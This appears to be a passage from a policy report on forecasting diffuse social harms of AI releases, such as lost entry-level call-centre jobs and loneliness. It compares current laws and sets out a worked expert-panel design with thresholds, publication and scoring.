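California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A diffuse harm, such as the loss of a million jobs over five years, would not meet this definition.

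New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets catastrophes. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks. They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but slow social changes don't produce an incident to report.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is much broader. It gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, so it covers diffuse harms. Companies don't have to follow it unless a customer or regulator requires them to.

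| Rule | Does it cover diffuse harms? | What must happen before release or use? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Possibly, if the company decides that they are systemic risks | Signatories assess the model and judge the risks acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Partly, but one user at a time | From December 2027, public bodies and some firms assess a high-risk system before first using it |
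| SB 53 | No | Large developers publish a framework, and summarise their risk assessments by the time of release |
| RAISE Act | No | From January 2027, large developers publish a safety framework |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Yes | Nothing, unless the organisation chooses to follow it |

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, and between 70% and 86% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that assessing risks before release would be effective. Because the survey measured what experts believe would work, the environmental audits are a better guide to what happens when a law requires predictions.

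### Releasing a model gradually

If even the effects of a shipping channel are hard to predict, a company might do better to release its model gradually. It could start with a few countries or a small share of its customers, measure the effects, and expand only if they look acceptable. Nobody knows how people will use a new kind of AI until they have it, and OpenAI learned more about its GPT-4o update from a weekend of use than from its tests.

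Gradual release has an advantage over forecasting because the places that don't yet have the model provide a comparison group. The EU code lists gradual release among possible safety measures. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on how people use a model after release can help them assess systemic risks.

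A technology is easy to change while it is new, but a company may not learn which changes are needed until so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it became known as Collingridge's dilemma.

In an invented example, the share of call centres that use voice AI doubles every six months. Its effect on trainee hiring becomes visible only when 10% of call centres use it. The official figures take six months to appear, and by then the share is 20%. The AI company and the government need another six months to agree on a response, and by then it is 40%. Many of those call centres have already closed their training departments and signed long contracts for the software. Even if the AI company withdraws the model, the trainees they didn't hire won't become the experienced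 supervisors they need five years later.

Habits can be just as hard to reverse. Someone who spends two years talking to a chatbot instead of seeing friends may find that the friends have stopped calling. If the company then shuts down the chatbot, that person could be lonelier than before.

A small trial may also fail to produce the harm at all. If one call centre in 20 stops hiring trainees during the trial, they can apply to the other 19, but if all 20 stop after the full release, they will have none left to apply to. The trial would correctly show that the model did little harm, even though the full release would cause a lot.

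Firms can sometimes undo a social effect quickly. For example, some companies that replaced their call-centre staff with AI rehired them shortly afterwards. An AI developer should rely on gradual release mainly for effects that appear soon and that it can undo. It can't rely on gradual release for a model whose weights anyone can download, because it can't take the copies back.

Forecasting and gradual release also work better together. The company can use a forecast to decide what to measure and what result should make it stop, then use the release to check the forecast. The Army Corps of Engineers did something like this when it blasted rock from the same Massachusetts channel, close to petroleum storage tanks. It promised to keep vibration at the nearest building on shore to 0.5 inches per second or less, and hired a contractor to measure every blast. Over 36 days of blasting, only three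 readings exceeded 0.23. The highest was 0.53, slightly above the limit and about the same as the contractor measured when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor.

An AI company could set a limit like this before a release, such as promising to stop adding customers if trainee hiring at its first hundred call centres falls more than 10% behind hiring at similar ones. The Corps could measure the effect of blasting at once and stop the same day. Hiring figures would take longer to come in, and the effect would keep growing in the meantime, so the company would need to set its limit well below the level of harm it was willing to accept.

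Companies may also say that stopping would achieve little while their rivals carry on, and for diffuse harms this will often be true. At the July meeting, the AI Office addressed a related argument, that a company should be allowed to proceed because its competitors may be releasing unsafe systems. It said companies should use clauses that allow this only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

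### Asking the people affected

A panel of economists and psychiatrists could exclude the people whose jobs and friendships are at stake. Someone has to choose what the panel forecasts, and that choice depends on what they think matters, even if the resulting numbers look neutral. An economist may think first of wages, while a call-centre worker may care more that no other job nearby has hours that fit around the school day.

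The people affected can improve the forecasts by taking part, since they often know things that experts don't. In at least one of the American projects, an outside comment correctly predicted an impact that the official forecasters had wrong. The US Environmental Protection Agency predicted the impact when it commented on a Corps of Engineers plan, and the Corps flatly denied it. That comment came from a government agency, but members of the public can point out mistakes through the same process.

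The stronger case for participation is about values, because predicting an outcome doesn't settle whether it is a harm. Suppose a panel confidently forecasts that within two years, a third of people over 80 who live alone will talk to an AI companion every day. Some may be delighted to have the company, while others may feel that it gives their families an excuse not to visit. A psychiatrist can forecast how many people will use the product and how their symptoms will change, but has no special authority to decide whether this is a good way to grow old.

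A probability doesn't show how much a harm matters. Suppose the panel forecasts that a voice model will eliminate 5,000 first jobs and save callers two million hours of waiting a year. That is 400 hours saved for each job lost. Two people who agree on every forecast should still disagree about the release if one thinks a first job is worth more than 400 hours of other people's time on hold and the other thinks it is worth less. It also matters that the people who lose the jobs are mostly not the people who save the time, which the ratio doesn't reflect.

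The rules on AI mostly leave participation optional. The EU code gives surveys and community consultations as examples of ways to gather information before a release, and regular conversations with affected people as an example of how to monitor a model afterwards. Article 27 requires an organisation to list the groups its AI system is likely to affect, but does not require it to consult them.

Public participation can miss the people most affected by a diffuse harm, because they often don't know they will be affected. A public meeting about voice AI would attract call-centre workers and their unions, but not the 17-year-olds who would have applied for those jobs three years later. A company could invite a random sample of the public instead, but it would contain few people from any one affected group. The need for secrecy is another obstacle, as it is for large expert panels.

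The company can avoid most of the secrecy problem by asking the public about outcomes instead of the model. People don't need to see a new chatbot to say how they would weigh a small rise in loneliness against easier access to advice. The company could ask them once a year and apply their answers to several releases. It should not replace the experts' probabilities with the public's, since laypeople were even more overconfident than experts in forecasting COVID-19. But if the company lets experts also decide what counts as a harm, it will be treating their personal values as part of their expertise.

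## A worked design for an expert panel before release

The design below is new and draws on evidence about forecasting, groups and elicitation. No company has run it, and several of its choices rest on judgment alone. It is a version of the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately, discuss, and then estimate privately again. A standing panel works for about eight weeks and delivers its forecasts before the company fixes a release date.

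Suppose the company has a voice model that answers customer-service calls. It could release the model to everyone at once, or it could stage the release, selling for the first year only to firms that together employ a tenth of the country's customer-service staff. Rivals sell slightly weaker models either way.

### Recruiting before there is a model

A company that starts recruiting when the model is nearly ready will probably run out of time. The survey by Karger and colleagues took more than four months. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which already had its members, answered its ninth set of questions in about three weeks, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a standing panel also lets organisers follow how each member's beliefs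 change.

The panel has 12 members. Hanea and colleagues report that the usual advice is to recruit 4 to 10 experts plus a few spares, because one outlier can distort the average of a group smaller than five. About a quarter of the participants in the Great Barrier Reef study left before the second round, so perhaps nine of the 12 will finish.

For a voice model, the panel could consist of three labour economists, two researchers who study how firms adopt technology, two psychologists, a political scientist who studies trust, a former call-centre manager, a recruiter of young workers and two superforecasters. The evidence favours a varied panel, but this mix is a judgment. Hanea and colleagues list "How diverse is diverse enough?" among the unanswered questions.

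An outside convenor, such as a university institute, chooses the panel's members and employs an analyst, a facilitator, and an adviser from the field to run it. The adviser helps write the questions and therefore can't answer them. Hanea and colleagues recommend that the analyst and facilitator have no stake in the decision. Nobody has measured how much a facilitator influences this kind of panel, so giving the facilitator a fixed script is a sensible precaution. Soares and colleagues describe a script that researchers used in remote workshops on hospital admissions.

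Each member spends about 20 hours on a release, including an hour of forecasting training. These are rough costs:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 12 members × 20 hours × $250 | $60,000 |
| Analyst, facilitator and adviser | 400 hours × $150 | $60,000 |
| Secure access and legal work | Lump sum | $30,000 |
| Data and scoring for two years | Lump sum | $30,000 |
| Total | | $180,000 |

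All of these figures are guesses. The total would be $144,000 at the $100 an hour that Karger and colleagues paid their experts, and $300,000 if both hourly rates doubled. A company will object more to the eight weeks than to the price.

### Week by week

| Week | What happens | Hours per member | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Members use the model alone and read the company's plans | 4 | Judgment |
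| 2 | Members privately list possible harms | 1 | Evidence that groups neglect what only one member knows |
| 3 | The analyst turns harms into questions | 1 | Evidence that vague predictions can't be scored |
| 4 | Members answer calibration questions | 2 | Evidence on overconfidence, little of it about social harms |
| 5 | Members make first estimates | 5 | Evidence on anchoring and dominance |
| 6 | Two groups of six discuss the estimates | 3 | Evidence mostly from general-knowledge questions |
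| 7 | Members make second estimates, which the analyst combines | 2 | Evidence from the reef study and Cooke's panels |
| 8 | Dissenters write a minority view, and the convenor delivers the report | 1 | Judgment |

In week 1, the members also receive test results, prices and sales plans, because using the model shows them only what it can do. Until the first estimates are in, the convenor withholds any figure for how many fewer staff a trial customer needed. The panel should eventually see that evidence, but seeing it earlier would strongly anchor their estimates.

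The convenor merges the private lists from week 2, removes the names, and picks about four harms for the panel to estimate. At least one should be a harm that only one member listed. Both the number four and this requirement are judgment calls. The final report lists the other harms as ones the panel did not estimate.

Four harms might produce eight questions. *How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson, 2016) includes a pilot test in its list of steps. Two outsiders could do one in an afternoon by explaining how they would settle each question. Small differences in wording can decide whether an event counts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast when a major government would restrict the initial public release of an AI system. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not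 count this because the models had already been released.

The main question for the voice model is how many people under 25 will start customer-service jobs in the second year after release. Layoffs would be a bad indicator here because they don't include trainees whom firms never hired. Their causes are also disputed. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* reports that US employers tied more than 100,000 layoffs directly to AI in the first half of 2026, and that people dispute how many of these were really corrections after too much hiring in the pandemic.

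The ten calibration questions take the same form as the real ones, because Hanea and colleagues see no reason to think that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. Members answer each of the eight real questions twice, once for an immediate release and once for a staged one, which makes 26 answers including the calibration questions. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions is a reasonable day's work, so members need at least two sittings.

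The facilitator starts the discussion with the members whose estimates are furthest from the middle and asks what they know that the others may not. Members can also question one of the company's trial customers. The members then estimate again in private.

The report reaches the people deciding on the release at the end of week 8. Until then, the company should not announce a date or sign contracts that depend on one. This recommendation is a judgment, but it is easy to defend because few managers will cancel a launch event over a 17% chance of harm.

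### Five panellists and one question

In this invented example, 100,000 people under 25 started customer-service jobs last year. Five panellists forecast how many will do so in the second year after release, assuming that the company chose its plan by tossing a coin.

In the first round, the recruiter's best guess for an immediate release was 45,000. The discussion revealed that she had counted only full-time jobs. These are the second estimates for an immediate release, in thousands of people:

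| Panellist | Lowest, best guess, highest | Confidence | 80% range | Chance of fewer than 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour economist | 84, 90, 96 | 60% | 82–98 | 0% |
| Adoption researcher | 80, 88, 96 | 80% | 80–96 | 0% |
| Former call-centre manager | 55, 70, 85 | 60% | 50–90 | 60% |
| Recruiter | 75, 85, 90 | 50% | 69–93 | 25% |
| Superforecaster | 78, 92, 102 | 80% | 78–102 | 1% |

The analyst gets the 80% ranges from the raw ones with IDEA's usual adjustment.

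To combine the forecasts, the analyst needs a full set of probabilities from each person. A simple way to get one is to spread half of the probability evenly below the best guess and half evenly above it, so that 10% falls beyond each end of the 80% range. For the manager, whose best guess is 70,000, this puts half between 45,000 and 70,000 and half between 70,000 and 95,000. The probability between 70,000 and 75,000 is then 10%, so his chance of fewer than 75,000 is 60%.

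If *F*ᵢ(*x*) is panellist *i*'s probability that the number will be below *x*, the combined probability is

*F*(*x*) = (*F*₁(*x*) + *F*₂(*x*) + *F*₃(*x*) + *F*₄(*x*) + *F*₅(*x*)) ÷ 5.

For 75,000, this is about 17%. The combined median is 86,500, where *F* reaches 50%, and the 80% range runs from 67,000 to 97,000. Averaging the ends of the five ranges would have given 72,000 to 96,000, which understates the manager's worry. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that this shortcut adds more error with equal weights than with performance weights, so a panel that weights everyone equally has more reason to avoid it.

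The zeros in the table are too low because these simple shapes end abruptly, so the convenor should also ask each member directly for the chance of fewer than 75,000.

The same five people give these estimates for a staged release:

| Panellist | Lowest, best guess, highest | Confidence | 80% range | Chance of fewer than 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour economist | 86, 92, 98 | 60% | 84–100 | 0% |
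| Adoption researcher | 82, 90, 98 | 80% | 82–98 | 0% |
| Former call-centre manager | 64, 79, 91 | 60% | 59–95 | 42% |
| Recruiter | 78, 88, 93 | 50% | 72–96 | 18% |
| Superforecaster | 79, 93, 103 | 80% | 79–103 | 0% |

The combined median is now about 89,000, with an 80% range of 73,000 to 99,000, and the chance of fewer than 75,000 is 12%.

It is better to estimate the effect of staging from the difference between each panellist's answers for the two plans than from the combined ranges. Those ranges overlap almost completely, but most of each range reflects doubts that apply to both plans, such as what the economy will do. Going by their best guesses, the five panellists think staging would let 2,000, 2,000, 9,000, 3,000 and 1,000 more young people start work that year. The average is 3,400, or 2,000 without the manager's 9,000.

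The report should include the manager's view and his reasons for it. He argues that high staff turnover lets firms shrink quickly, and that the company's model is the first that callers will tolerate, so rivals' models are no substitute. If he is right about the callers, the other four panelists have underestimated how much a staged release would achieve. The company could check this by comparing how often callers hang up on its model and on a rival's.

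### Making a forecast bind a decision

Before the members make their first estimates, the company's board commits to a rule. For example, if the panel gives at least a 15% chance that fewer than 75,000 young people will start these jobs, the company will stage the release unless the board explains in writing why it won't. In this example, the panel's estimate is above 15% for an immediate release and below 15% for a staged one.

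The 15% and the 75,000 depend on how bad the board, and preferably the public, thinks the outcome would be, so they can't be derived from the evidence. Other industries set such numbers. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The regulator, not the manufacturer, chose that number. Ahmad and colleagues likewise want red teaming to be accompanied by thresholds set externally.

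The rule uses one question and one probability. Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on thought that thresholds set in advance would probably need simpler, more repeatable models than exploratory work does. A weighted index of eight harms would cover more, but the board could argue for months about the weights.

The panel's estimate of 17% is too rough for the company to let a 15% threshold decide the release automatically. Leaving out one panellist at a time gives estimates ranging from 7% to 22%. The threshold therefore only determines who has to justify their position. The board has to argue for going ahead if the estimate is above 15%, while a critic has to argue for delay if it is below.

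The board must also answer the minority view. It lists each recommendation, accepts or rejects it, and gives its reasons, as OpenAI did with outside experts' advice on its gpt-oss models. A board could still give an empty answer, but that would be harder to do with a numbered claim than with a general concern.

After a staged release, an indicator can trigger action without another meeting. The firms in the first stage would normally hire about 2,500 young people a quarter. If each hire were independent, chance alone would typically move that number by about 50, or 2%. Firms actually hire in batches, so the real variation is larger, and falling 5% behind similar firms in one quarter could easily be luck. The company might therefore investigate after one such quarter and stop adding customers after two in a row, though both numbers are judgments.

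The company can also limit how customers use the model. For the first year, its contracts could allow the model to answer calls only at night or when every human agent is busy. That would test the technology without removing the daytime calls that trainees learn from. The company can check call times on its own servers.

### Getting under the threshold

A company that wanted to release immediately could get the 17% below 15% in several ways without altering anybody's forecast.

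It could ask about 70,000 young starters instead of 75,000, and the panel's own estimates would then give a chance of 12.5%. It could find a reason not to invite the manager, and the chance would fall to 7%. Or it could switch to performance weights after seeing the calibration scores, and if only the labour economist and the adoption researcher kept any weight, the chance would be close to zero.

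A threshold for the effect of a single release would be even easier to pass, since staging reduces the risk by only about five percentage points. But a threshold for the total risk makes a company responsible for its rivals' products as well, so choosing between the two is a judgment about fairness as much as about forecasting. The design uses the total risk to decide whether the board has to respond, and the difference in risk between the plans to decide which response is worthwhile.

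Publication would prevent the simplest tricks. Before week 5, the convenor gives someone outside the company a date-stamped copy of the questions, the threshold, the members' names and the method for combining their estimates. On release day, the convenor publishes all of this with every member's estimates, so that anyone can redo the arithmetic and would notice if a question had changed.

Publication doesn't help if the company picks agreeable experts, or commissions three panels and publishes only one. An outside convenor who chooses the members and registers every panel would help with both problems. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reports a survey in which third-party audits before release were among the three measures that stood out as effective and feasible.

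A convenor who depends on one company's fees has a reason to please it. To reduce that dependence, several companies could pay into a common fund, and the convenor should not sell them other services. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised the same concern about organisations that work for a developer and later audit it. A government could also appoint the convenor. According to *AI's economic reckoning*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has called for a public-private board of technical experts to test frontier models, at first voluntarily. Such a board could run this panel if it also hired labour-market experts.

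### Secrecy, money and moving targets

Panellists will know details of an unreleased product, and companies take leaks seriously. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Panellists who have read about the firings may well keep quiet when they are unsure whether they may share something.

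The contract should therefore state what members may say, to whom and when. The convenor could give the company ten days to point out trade secrets or security risks, then publish everything else on release day without needing the company's approval. If the company cancels the release, the convenor would publish the forecasts after a year. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study supported tiers of disclosure, with general findings made public and sensitive details shared only with trusted bodies. They also suggested legal protection for people who disclose a risk before anyone has fixed it. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may prefer that the forecasts not be put in writing.

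Panellists could also profit from early access. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) describes criminal charges against a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million by betting on the site Polymarket with confidential search data. OpenAI has fired an employee over similar allegations, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Panellists should agree not to trade shares in AI companies or call-centre firms, or bet on related events, until the forecasts are public, though this will deter some good economists.

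The convenor pays a flat hourly fee and appoints members for three years, so that nobody's next invitation depends on giving a convenient answer. This won't remove every bias. Soares and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate the chance of outcomes they want, even without an explicit conflict of interest. For example, a member who enjoys using the model may hope that it turns out well.

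Frequent model updates are the hardest constraint. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and at eight weeks each, a panel would have spent 40 weeks on them. The full procedure only makes sense for releases that add a new ability, reach a new kind of user or cut the price sharply. For smaller releases, the convenor keeps a list of the assumptions behind the last forecast and, when an assumption changes, asks members to revise only the answers that depend on it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study generally agreed that important new evidence should trigger revisions, in addition to any scheduled ones.

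The same list helps if the model changes during the eight weeks. The panel starts with an early version, and by week 7 the company may have improved it or changed its price. Members then get two days to revise the affected answers. If the final model differs greatly from what they considered, the forecast is about a different product, and the company should start again from week 5.

### The nearest proposals

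The closest published proposal is the economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). It proposes that an outside or government agency forecast how likely dangerous events would be if a company deployed its model. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause, which would end when the forecast had fallen for a fixed period. Companies that hid information would face fines, prosecution, or the loss of permission to train or deploy models.

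Abaluck's forecasters are mainly AI models with read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. They could update their forecasts far more often than 12 busy people. Abaluck wants the agency to validate them against human forecasters before relying on them, and to check their calibration by having them also forecast frequent events, such as model release dates. Jackson and colleagues' objection to simulated experts also applies here, because the forecasters would have the same kind of architecture as the models they assess.

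The proposal covers only catastrophes. Its sample question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people, with the model as a substantial contributing factor. Nobody can trace a diffuse harm to one model like this, so for diffuse harms a panel has to compare two release plans instead. Abaluck agrees in principle that comparing remedies is more useful for decisions, but expects the answers to depend heavily on the details of each remedy. A company choosing between two specific release plans already has those details.

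The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel makes paired forecasts. Its median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The forecasts in each pair assume different futures for AI in general, which no company can choose between.

In-house economists have produced something similar. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, traces how three possible paths for AI would affect the US economy by 2030. On the mildest path, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, and on the most extreme, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. These paths also describe AI as a whole rather than a single model. A release panel could use such a model of the economy to check that its estimates are consistent with one another,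 but only after its members have made their initial estimates.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls forecasting AI's many effects on society a central goal of risk assessment. The research it describes includes updating forecasts with field tests and usage data, which requires somebody to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Scores at 6, 12 and 24 months

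The convenor, and not the company, scores the forecasts. The questions come due at different times so that the next panel doesn't have to wait two years to learn anything:

| Months after release | Question | What a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | What share of large call centres let AI handle whole calls? | Members misjudged adoption |
| 12 | How far does hiring of under-25s at firms with the model lag behind similar firms? | Members misjudged what firms do after adopting it |
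| 24 | How many people under 25 started customer-service jobs in the second year? | The errors did not cancel out |

Suppose the company stages the release, and at six months adoption is above the ranges that ten of the 12 members gave. This looks like a shared error. The convenor should tell the next panel about it before they make their estimates, and should recruit somebody who buys software for call centres.

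By 24 months, 78,000 young people have started work. The combined range for a staged release, 73,000 to 99,000, contains that figure. Among the individual ranges, only the manager's and the recruiter's do. The combined median was 11,000 too high, but if extending the old trend would have given 98,000, the panel still did better than the trend. The manager was off by only 1,000, but the company shouldn't rely on him next time because of one question, since somebody always comes closest.

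Once each member has 20 scored answers, the convenor can start to correct individuals. If a member's 80% ranges are well calibrated, about 16 of the 20 should contain the truth, and there is a 3% chance that 12 or fewer will. But in a panel of 12 well-calibrated members, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will score that low through bad luck. The convenor should therefore not remove a member with 12 hits, but should tell them about the problem and widen their next ranges by the amount that would have made their old ranges contain 16 of the 20 answers. Ten calibration questions and a few early results from each release would produce 20 scored answers after two releases.

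The convenor also calculates a performance-weighted forecast each time and publishes it next to the equally weighted one. If the performance-weighted forecast is more accurate over several releases on the hiring questions, and not only on the calibration questions, the panel can start using it for hiring. The loneliness forecasts would keep equal weights until there was a similar record for them.
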